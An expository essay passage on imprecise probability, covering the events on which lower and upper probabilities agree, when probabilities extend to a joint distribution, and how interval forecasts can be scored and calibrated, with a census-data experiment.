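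### Where lower and upper probabilities agree

One can also start with a lower probability $\underline P$ and an upper probability $\overline P$ for every event and look for the events on which the two agree. Derr and Williamson prove that these events form a pre-Dynkin system under three conditions. The first is that $\overline P(A)=1-\underline P(\text{not }A)$ for every event $A$. The other two concern unions of mutually exclusive events. The upper probability of the union must be at most the sum of the events' upper probabilities, and its lower probability must be at least the sum of their lower probabilities. Coherent lower and upper probabilities meet all three conditions.

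The proof is short. If $\underline P(A)=\overline P(A)$, subtracting both from 1 shows that the bounds also agree on "not $A$". If they agree on two mutually exclusive events $A$ and $B$, then

$$\underline P(A)+\underline P(B)\le\underline P(A\cup B)\le\overline P(A\cup B)\le\overline P(A)+\overline P(B).$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. No similar argument works for $A\cap B$. The theorem fills a small gap in de Finetti's work. He knew that a coherent assignment to some events fixes exact probabilities for certain others, as it does for $\{3,4\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ in the example, but did not say what kind of collection these events form.

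For some imprecise probabilities, the collection is very small. Conditional value at risk, for example, gives bounds that agree only on events with probability 0 or 1.

Every pre-Dynkin system is a union of ordinary algebras, which Derr and Williamson call its blocks. The blocks are the maximal collections of events whose intersections all stay inside the system. Every event belongs to at least one block, because an event, its complement, the empty set and the whole set already form an algebra. The bank's system has two blocks, one for each agency's file. Ordinary probability theory holds within each file and fails only for questions that need both files.

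### Probabilities that cannot be extended

Unlike the bank's two numbers, which fit many joint distributions, some probabilities on a pre-Dynkin system fit none. In *Extending states on finite concrete logics*, De Simone, Navara and Pták give an example that uses all the pairs from $\{1,2,3,4\}$. Pairs that contain 1 have probability 0, and the other pairs have probability 1. These numbers obey all the rules, since the probabilities of each pair and its complement add up to 1, but De Simone and colleagues calculate that a joint distribution would need $P(\{1\}) = -1/2$. In the bank's terms, one agency reports that nobody has a high income, another that nobody owns a home, and a third that nobody is in the group "both or neither". These reports cannot all be true, because an applicant with neither attribute belongs to that group.

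Alfred Horn and Alfred Tarski found the exact condition for an extension in 1948. For any finite lists of events $A_1,\ldots,A_n$ and $B_1,\ldots,B_m$ in the system,

$$\sum_k 1_{B_k}(\omega)\ge\sum_j 1_{A_j}(\omega)\ \text{ for every outcome }\omega\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sum_k P(B_k)\ge\sum_j P(A_j).$$

If at least as many $B$s as $A$s occur whatever happens, the $B$s must have at least as much total probability. In the impossible example, every outcome belongs to at least one of $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,4\}$, so their probabilities should add up to at least 1, but they add up to 0. A bettor who took these probabilities as fair prices would give away tickets on all three pairs, and at least one ticket would always win.

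Coherence rules out this kind of sure loss. Derr and Williamson prove that a probability on a pre-Dynkin system is coherent exactly when it extends to an ordinary probability on all events. One direction is easy, because an ordinary probability is coherent and remains so when some of the events are ignored. The other uses Walley's theorem that a coherent bettor can always set prices for further events and remain coherent. Derr and Williamson admit that specialists in imprecise probability may not find the result surprising. It is valuable because it connects two literatures. Researchers in quantum probability have discussed extensions since 1969, while Walley does not mention Horn and Tarski in his book.

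Physicists call measurements contextual when no joint distribution fits all their results. Derr and Williamson translate contextuality as incoherence, which makes the credal set empty and leaves no bounds to compute. Credal sets therefore don't help with one of the cases that motivate their use.

Statisticians know of a similar problem with tables. If a table for attributes $X$ and $Y$ and another for $Y$ and $Z$ have the same totals for $Y$, some joint table for all three attributes always exists. Adding a table for $X$ and $Z$ can make this impossible. For example, if all three attributes are yes/no, and $X$ always differs from $Y$ and $Y$ from $Z$, then $X$ and $Z$ must always be the same, so no joint table can match a third table in which they sometimes differ.

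### From precise events to credal sets and back

Fixing more events makes the credal set smaller. To make this exact, Derr and Williamson choose a reference probability $\psi$ on all events and define two maps. For a collection of events $\mathcal A$ and a set of probabilities $Q$,

$$m(\mathcal A)=\{\nu:\nu(A)=\psi(A)\text{ for all }A\in\mathcal A\},\qquad m^\circ(Q)=\{A:\nu(A)=\psi(A)\text{ for all }\nu\in Q\}.$$

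The first map, $m$, takes a set of events to the credal set of all probabilities that agree with $\psi$ on those events. The second takes a set of probabilities to the pre-Dynkin system of events on which they all agree with $\psi$. If $\mathcal A$ contains every event, $m(\mathcal A)$ contains only $\psi$. If $\mathcal A$ contains only the empty set and the whole set, $m(\mathcal A)$ contains every probability. Pre-Dynkin systems therefore provide a scale from complete precision to complete ignorance. Pooling the events of two systems leaves only the probabilities in both credal sets.

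If there are finitely many outcomes and all have positive probability under $\psi$, going from a pre-Dynkin system to its credal set and back returns the same system. If some outcomes have probability zero, it may not. For example, when $\psi$ gives the first of three outcomes probability 1, the other two must have probability 0, so going to the credal set and back yields every event. Whether the result extends to infinitely many outcomes is an open question.

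Going from a credal set to its precise events and back can lose information. Suppose the bank learned that $t$ lies between 0.05 and 0.15. This would not make any further event precise, so the process would restore the full range from 0 to 0.2. A pre-Dynkin system records which events have exact probabilities but cannot express partial knowledge about the rest.

Decisions usually depend on expected gains and losses, so Derr and Williamson extend the theory from events to gambles, functions that assign a number to each outcome. The gambles whose lower and upper expectations agree form a linear subspace, so sums and multiples of such gambles also have precise expectations. The proof uses the same chain of inequalities as the one for events.

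Suppose the bank gains €300 from each high-income applicant and €200 from each home owner, so an applicant with both attributes brings in €500. The expected gain per applicant is $0.5\times300+0.2\times200=190$ euros for every value of $t$, even though the probability of gaining €500 is unknown. For gains $x_1,\ldots,x_4$, the expectation is precise exactly when $x_1+x_4=x_2+x_3$. The bank's gain depends on both files, so it belongs to neither block. Each block of precise events therefore corresponds to its own linear space, while the gains with precise expectations form a single larger one. Derr and Williamson leave the full explanation of this mismatch as an open question.

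### The case for choosing one extension

A defender of the standard theory can accept all of this and still pick one joint distribution. A Bayesian would put a prior on $t$ and average. Another common choice is the maximum-entropy distribution, the most evenly spread one that fits the known numbers. For the bank, this makes income and home ownership independent, so $t=0.5\times0.2=0.1$. The approach has a good record, since logistic regression and several other standard classifiers are maximum-entropy methods, according to *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2020).

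For long-run frequencies, Derr and Williamson cite the mathematician Andrei Khrennikov's objection that the extension is not unique and cannot be verified from observed frequencies. They handle the non-uniqueness by using lower and upper probabilities instead of a single extension. Khrennikov's objection is convincing for the even and rainy days. Maximum entropy would give their joint occurrence a probability of 1/4, but the frequency keeps moving past that value and never settles on it.

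Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, gives an extreme example of non-uniqueness. Suppose an event has probability zero on every trial in an endless series. Under the usual extension, the event almost surely never occurs. Vovk constructs another extension that agrees with the usual one about everything that depends on a fixed finite number of trials, but under which the event is certain to occur eventually. The standard theory excludes Vovk's extension by requiring probabilities to add up over infinitely many exclusive events, but Vovk notes that Kolmogorov himself thought the empirical meaning of this axiom almost impossible to explain.

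The objection is weaker for the bank, because a true joint frequency exists and the bank could estimate it if it had permission to link a sample of records. Until then, the bank could mistake a guess for knowledge. If a mailing costs €5 per applicant and earns €100 from each applicant with both attributes, the maximum-entropy forecast is a profit of €5 per applicant. The credal set allows anything from a loss of €5 to a profit of €15.

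Eban, Mezuman and Globerson had already made a practical version of this complaint in *Discrete Chebyshev Classifiers* (2014). They pointed out that maximum entropy in effect assumes conditional independence and does not aim at accurate predictions. Their classifier minimises the worst-case loss over all distributions that fit the available tables. The calculation is feasible for some kinds of table but generally needs approximation. In their tests, the classifier was competitive with other methods that used the same inputs. The worst-case approach is therefore usable, but these results are not evidence that refusing to choose a joint distribution gives better predictions.

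### Groups, individuals and practical use

Social scientists use the term intersectionality for the joint effect of several attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, on a person's social outcomes. Derr and Williamson explicitly speculate that results about which events can have precise probabilities may help to study it empirically, and their conference poster lists the topic as future work. The theory shows that separate default rates for women and for immigrants need not determine the rate for immigrant women. But researchers can often find that rate by counting defaults among immigrant women, and leaving it out of a model could hide a disadvantage as easily as prevent an unjustified prediction.

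Derr and Williamson see the missing probabilities as a strength where predictions about individuals would be harmful, forbidden or impossible to justify. A lender could assign precise probabilities to broad groups but none to a profile shared by three people, which fits Höltgen and Williamson's doubts about such profiles. How to choose the groups remains open, and it can't be settled from the data, because every combination of recorded attributes has a frequency in any finite data set.

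The theory also lacks a learning algorithm, experiments and guarantees for finite samples. Derr and Williamson acknowledge that probabilities on pre-Dynkin systems are mathematically cumbersome and that few standard theorems carry over to them, so they embed these probabilities in credal sets. They suggest that their expectations on linear subspaces could make machine learning robust to unknown dependencies, possibly after more work on computation. That work would have to handle much larger problems than the bank example, which has four outcomes. Thirty yes/no attributes have more than a billion possible combinations, and the direct method used for the bank needs an unknown probability for each one.

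## How should a forecast made of several probabilities be judged?

A credal set can come from drifting frequencies, events without a joint probability or differences between groups. In each case, a forecaster who uses it may announce a 20 to 30 per cent chance of rain. Once it has rained or stayed dry, somebody has to judge how good the forecast was.

A common way to judge a precise forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and a dry day as 0. A forecast of 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 expects a smaller penalty from reporting 0.3 than from reporting any other number, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. A rule is only weakly proper if other reports can match the honest report's expected penalty but never improve on it.

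### Why no single score rewards honest intervals

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no continuous scoring rule that returns a single number is strictly proper for interval forecasts. For example, one rule applies the Brier score to the more favourable end of the interval, which is the upper end if it rains and the lower end if it stays dry. Under this rule an interval from 0 to 1 is never penalised, so every forecaster does best by reporting it. If the width of the interval is added to the penalty, the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 receives a penalty of 9/16 whether or not it rains, while a precise forecast of 0.5 receives 1/4. A forecaster who believes the interval therefore does better by reporting 0.5.

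More complicated formulas fail too. Every forecast of rain has just two possible penalties, one for rain and one for a dry day. As a precise forecast rises from 0 to 1, its penalty for rain falls and its penalty for a dry day rises, both continuously. Take any interval and find the precise forecast with the same penalty for rain. If this forecast's penalty for a dry day is no larger than the interval's, nobody has a reason to report the interval. If it is larger, the interval is at least as good in both cases, and someone who believes the precise number has no reason to report that. (If no precise forecast has the same penalty for rain, the same trouble arises at a forecast of 0 or 1.)

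Seidenfeld and his co-authors avoid this problem by keeping two scores, one for each end of the interval, and comparing forecasts on the first score before the second. A forecaster who judges by the worst case then does best by reporting both ends honestly. The problem returns if the two scores are added together. A forecaster who knows nothing would then receive a penalty of 2 for reporting the interval from 0 to 1, but only 1.5 for reporting 0.5, whatever happens.

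Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler, and later Miriam Schoenfield, proved further impossibility results, which Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) summarise in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. According to that summary, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler showed that the necessary compromises can reward false precision, and Schoenfield showed that any continuous rule either becomes degenerate or fails to be calibrated in natural decision problems.

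### Scoring the decision that follows

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) think that earlier attempts left out the data model and the decision. Their main data model comes from their work on two kinds of imprecision. In it, each observation has its own precise distribution from a credal set $\mathcal P$. Each distribution might belong to a different country or group of people. The decision is a choice between actions, with a loss $\ell(a,\omega)$ for each action $a$ and outcome $\omega$.

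Given a forecast $Q$, which may be a set, the agent takes the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over $Q$. The forecaster's score is the loss that follows:

$$a_Q=\arg\min_a\,\sup_{q\in Q}E_q[\ell(a,\omega)],\qquad S_\ell(Q,\omega)=\ell(a_Q,\omega).$$

Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day gives a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one gives a loss of 0.9. If the forecast is a 5 to 15 per cent chance of rain, the worst-case expected loss is $0.15\times0.9=0.135$ without an umbrella and $0.95\times0.1=0.095$ with one. The agent therefore takes the umbrella, and the forecaster's score is 0.1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The long-run score is the upper expectation of these losses over $\mathcal P$, which is the average loss in the worst group.

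This rule is weakly proper for every loss function, because if the forecast is $\mathcal P$ itself, the agent minimises the quantity that determines the score, and no other fixed forecast can do better. It is not strictly proper. In the umbrella example, any precise forecast above 10 per cent leads to the same action as the interval, so it does equally well. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for every loss function there is some credal set for which one of its members does as well as the whole set.

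They recover a stronger property, which they call "strong" propriety, by letting the loss function vary. For any forecast that differs from $\mathcal P$ (two sets count as the same if they have the same closed convex hull), there is some decision on which $\mathcal P$ scores strictly better. For example, if the true interval for the probability of rain is 0.2 to 0.3 and a rival forecast is 0.2 to 0.4, the agent can be given a choice between losing 1 if it rains and losing 0.35 for certain. With the true interval, the agent takes the risk, for a worst-case expected loss of 0.3. With the rival interval, the agent accepts the certain loss of 0.35. Strong propriety doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because no single loss function penalizes every wrong forecast.

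### When one number is enough

For one fixed loss function, the best forecast is often precise even though the data come from a set of distributions. For each distribution $P$, let $H_\ell(P\mid X)$ be the expected loss that remains for an agent who knows $P$ and sees the features $X$. With logarithmic loss, this is the ordinary conditional Shannon entropy. Now find the distribution with the largest entropy, the one that is hardest to predict:

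$$P^*\in\arg\max_{P\in \mathrm{co}(\mathcal P)}H_\ell(P\mid X),$$

where $\mathrm{co}(\mathcal P)$ is the closed convex hull of $\mathcal P$, which also contains mixtures of the groups. Using a theorem of Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid, Fröhlich and Williamson prove that $P^*(\cdot\mid x)$ is an optimal forecast if $P^*$ gives every feature value positive probability and recommends a unique action for each.

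Their counterexample, applied to the concert organiser, shows why the uniqueness condition matters. The organiser knows nothing about the weather and now has three options. Staying outdoors loses 2 if it is dry and 7 if it rains, a hall loses 6 and 3, and a marquee loses 4 and 5. The marquee has the best worst case, but its losses are the averages of the other two options' losses, so no precise forecast makes it the only best choice. Only a set of probabilities leads to it reliably. At a 50 per cent chance of rain, all three options have an expected loss of 4.5, and an organiser who breaks the tie by staying outdoors may lose 7.

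Where the condition holds, finding the best forecast amounts to group distributional robustness, which means training a model to minimise its loss on the group where that loss is highest. Fröhlich and Williamson know of no earlier work in machine learning that links this method to maximum entropy. Because of the link, $P^*$ depends on the loss function, unlike the true conditional probability in the standard model, so a robust model trained for one decision may be a poor guide to another. They use this to argue against proposals in the fairness literature to settle the predictions first and leave value judgements to the decision stage.

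### Calibration as a fair insurance premium

A forecast with a good score can still mislead the agent about how large the losses will be, so Fröhlich and Williamson add a second standard, calibration. A forecaster is usually called calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson instead ask whether the forecaster would break even as the agent's insurer, taking on the agent's actual loss in return for a premium equal to the upper expected loss according to the forecast.

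For a group $B$ of cases, such as all cloudy days or all days on which the agent carries an umbrella, the forecast is calibrated if

$$\overline E_{\mathcal P}\Big(1_B\,\big(S_\ell(Q,\omega)-\overline E_Q[S_\ell(Q,\cdot)]\big)\Big)=0.$$

The inner difference is the loss minus the premium. If the left side is negative or zero, the forecast is sub-calibrated, which means the forecaster may overcharge but does not lose money in the long run. Fröhlich and Williamson prefer errors in this direction because underestimating a loss is more dangerous than overestimating it.

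The generalized Bayes rule conditions every member of $\mathcal P$ on the features. It is calibrated for every loss function and every grouping in which each group has positive lower probability, provided that it conditions on those same groups. Any other calibrated forecast based on the same information predicts a loss at least as large. A forecast that uses strictly smaller sets understates the loss for some decision, while one that uses larger sets is always sub-calibrated but overstates the loss for some decision. The rule is therefore the only one calibrated for all decisions at once.

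The two standards can conflict. For example, suppose a feature $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In group 1, the probability of rain is 0.5 when $x=0$ and 0.1 when $x=1$. In group 2, these probabilities are swapped. The agent chooses a number, and its loss is the squared difference between that number and the outcome.

The robust choice is to forecast 0.3 everywhere. This is also the maximum-entropy forecast, because an equal mixture of the two groups has a 0.3 chance of rain at both values of $x$. The generalized Bayes rule forecasts the set from 0.1 to 0.5, and an agent who decides by the worst case then acts on 0.5. The expected losses in group 1 are shown below, and those in group 2 are the same with the two values of $x$ swapped.

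| | Forecast 0.3 | Forecast 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at $x=0$ | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Loss at $x=1$ | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Average loss | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Announced loss | 0.21 | 0.25 |

No forecast has a worst-case loss below 0.21. But at $x=0$, members of group 1 lose 0.29 when the forecaster has announced a loss of 0.21. With the set forecast, the loss is higher but matches the announced loss everywhere. It is higher because the agent guards against a rain probability of 0.5 at both values of $x$, although neither group has that probability at both.

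The precise forecast in this example is at least right on average, but in another of Fröhlich and Williamson's examples, which uses the umbrella losses from above, it is not. In country A, 40 per cent of days are cloudy, and it rains on 95 per cent of cloudy days and 5 per cent of sunny ones. In country B, 90 per cent of days are cloudy, and the figures for rain are 85 and 15 per cent. The best policy in both countries is to carry an umbrella only on cloudy days, which gives an average loss of 0.029 in A and 0.027 in B. Country A's probabilities are the maximum-entropy forecast and lead to this policy, but a forecaster who uses them in B predicts an average loss of only 0.009, a third of the true one. (Fröhlich and Williamson give the shortfall as 0.011, but their probabilities imply 0.018.) Under the generalized Bayes rule, the agent carries an umbrella every day, which gives an average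 loss of 0.059 in A, about twice that of the best policy.

This conflict disappears when there is a single true distribution, because the true conditional probability has the best score and is also calibrated. Fröhlich and Williamson think the conflict shows that scoring well and being calibrated are different virtues, a difference hidden in the precise case. They do not regard the conflict as a defect of imprecise probability.

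Two related papers from the group study calibration more generally. *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity* (Derr and Williamson, 2024) describes evaluation as a game between a forecaster, a gambler and nature. It shows that calibration and regret (how much worse a forecaster did than some alternative) are equivalent ways of evaluating forecasts. It also shows that forecasts are good for some outcomes exactly when the outcomes are random relative to the forecasts, which recalls von Mises's gambler. *Three Types of Calibration* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for wanting calibration. One is that forecasts should come true on average. The other, to which the insurance definition belongs, is that they should correctly estimate the losses of people who rely on them. For outcomes with two possible values, the two coincide under suitable conditions.

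### The census experiment

Fröhlich and Williamson tested these ideas on 2018 data from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. Their models predicted whether a person has a job from attributes such as age, education and marital status. The groups were the 50 states, from California with 302,640 records to Wyoming with 4,552. All the models were logistic, which means they turn a weighted sum of attributes into a probability.

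The two kinds of error carried different losses, $c$ for wrongly predicting that someone has a job and $1-c$ for wrongly predicting that someone has none, with $c$ equal to 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. To approximate the generalized Bayes rule, Fröhlich and Williamson fitted a separate model for each state and used all 50 predictions as the forecast. They trained the robust models on the mixture of states that was hardest to predict. The scores below are average test losses in the worst state, so lower is better.

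| Forecast | $c=0.1$ | $c=0.3$ | $c=0.7$ | $c=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, trained for the same $c$ | 0.0463 | 0.1050 | 0.1294 | 0.0579 |
| Robust, trained for $c=0.1$ | 0.0463 | 0.1054 | 0.1364 | 0.0779 |
| Robust, trained with logarithmic loss | 0.0476 | 0.1104 | 0.1331 | 0.0632 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0487 | 0.1120 | 0.1337 | 0.0709 |
| Generalized Bayes rule | 0.0504 | 0.1267 | 0.1440 | 0.0609 |

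At $c=0.9$, the robust model trained for $c=0.1$ did worse than ordinary training, which supports the claim that robustness depends on the decision. The generalized Bayes rule beat ordinary training there, but for each of the other three losses it scored worst of the seven forecasts in the experiment. With 50 states, an agent who guards against the worst state for each person does noticeably worse.

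The rule did much better on calibration. It almost never understated its loss, while the other forecasts often did, sometimes by a lot. But any sufficiently wide set avoids understating losses, so the result doesn't show that the 50 models gave sets of the right size.

The ranking changed on a much smaller heart disease data set, which had two age groups and fewer than 700 training records for people over 60. At $c=0.9$, the generalized Bayes rule had the best test score, 0.0482, and the robust model trained for that loss scored 0.0886, worse than ordinary training at 0.0705. The robust model had done much better on its training data, so its guarantee did not carry over to new cases. Fröhlich and Williamson ask readers to treat all these experiments as evidence that such effects can occur, not that they generally do.

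The theory defines calibration relative to a credal set that nobody observes, so the experiments use records from each group in its place. Benedikt Höltgen's *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) starts from observed outcomes instead. Höltgen calls precise predictions $p_1,\ldots,p_d$ calibrated on a finite set of events if their sum equals the number of events that occur. If this holds on every set of events with the same utility, a person can predict the total utility exactly, without assuming any true probabilities. For imprecise predictions, Höltgen uses a weaker criterion, which allows for risk aversion.

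One can check this kind of calibration on a sample. If predictions for a population are off by 0.2 on average, fewer than 0.4 per cent of all possible samples of 500 would have an error below 0.05. As in Höltgen and Williamson's finite-population theorem, one still needs a reason to think the sample is not among the unrepresentative ones.

### Accuracy, pessimism and suspended judgement

Philosophers who study imprecise beliefs usually want a measure of accuracy that does not depend on any particular decision. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, treats accuracy as closeness to what happened. If it rains on neither Wednesday nor Thursday, a 3 per cent forecast of rain for Wednesday was more accurate than a 14 per cent forecast for Thursday. To extend this to imprecise forecasts, Konek represents a forecaster's opinion by the set of bets they find acceptable. The opinion can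 err by including bad bets or omitting good ones, and the score averages the two kinds of error. Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, had argued that imprecise probability works in practice but lacks the accuracy-based justification that Bayesian methods have.

Konek's approach suits someone who wants to evaluate an opinion before knowing how anyone will use it. But according to Singh and colleagues, the 2019 rules depend on the Hurwicz criterion, a weighted average of the best and worst cases, so someone still has to decide how optimistic or cautious to be when setting the weight.

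Fröhlich and Williamson's rule does not reward forecasters for honestly expressing ignorance. If the data come from one distribution that the forecaster doesn't know, the best forecast under the rule is still the true conditional probability. They conjecture that earlier attempts ended in impossibility theorems because they combined a precise data model with imprecise beliefs. For that situation, they suggest building a credal set around an estimate and proving that the set is wide enough to be sub-calibrated with high probability, but they leave this to future work. They have therefore changed the problem more than they have solved the original one, although the new problem is probably closer to what a bank or a weather service faces when its model has to serve several groups.

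Another objection to Fröhlich and Williamson's reliance on the worst case is that it leaves no room for suspending judgement, a freedom many advocates of imprecise probability value. Walley's bettor suspends judgement at prices inside the interval, whereas their agent always acts, and a wider forecast only makes the agent more cautious. They concede that imprecision in their framework means pessimism more than indecision and that some advocates may be dissatisfied. They reply that the worst case makes sense both as an agent's attitude and as a way to add up losses across groups, and that the two must match for the mathematics to work. They tentatively doubt that other decision rules would allow a similar theory, though the Hurwicz criterion might be a starting point. These are good reasons to begin with the worst case, but they don't show that a cautious agent is better off than one who can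 decline to act.

Singh and colleagues want the forecast's user to choose the attitude. They first prove their own impossibility theorem. If an honest report must be at least as good as any other according to every member of the forecaster's credal set, the score must be the same for all reports. They attribute this to indecision, because different members of the set favour different reports. If the user announces in advance how to combine the set's probabilities, the forecaster can rank the reports, but can also replace the set with one number. A forecaster who believes the probability is between 0.2 and 0.3, and knows that the user will act on the midpoint, loses nothing by reporting 0.25.

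Their solution is to randomise. The user announces the distribution of a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, but draws the weight only after the forecaster reports. If the report is the interval from 0.2 to 0.3, the user acts on $0.2(1-\lambda)+0.3\lambda$, and the forecaster receives a share of the user's gain. If the forecaster reported 0.25 instead, the user would act on 0.25 whatever the draw, but the forecaster, applying the drawn weight to the honest interval, would usually prefer another number. The resulting rule is strictly proper if every weight is possible and every precise probability has a unique best action. The theorems do not apply to it because the score depends on a random draw as well as on the forecast and the outcome. However, the rule requires forecasters to resolve their own indecision with whatever weight the user draws, and someone who has suspended judgement may have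 no reason to do that.
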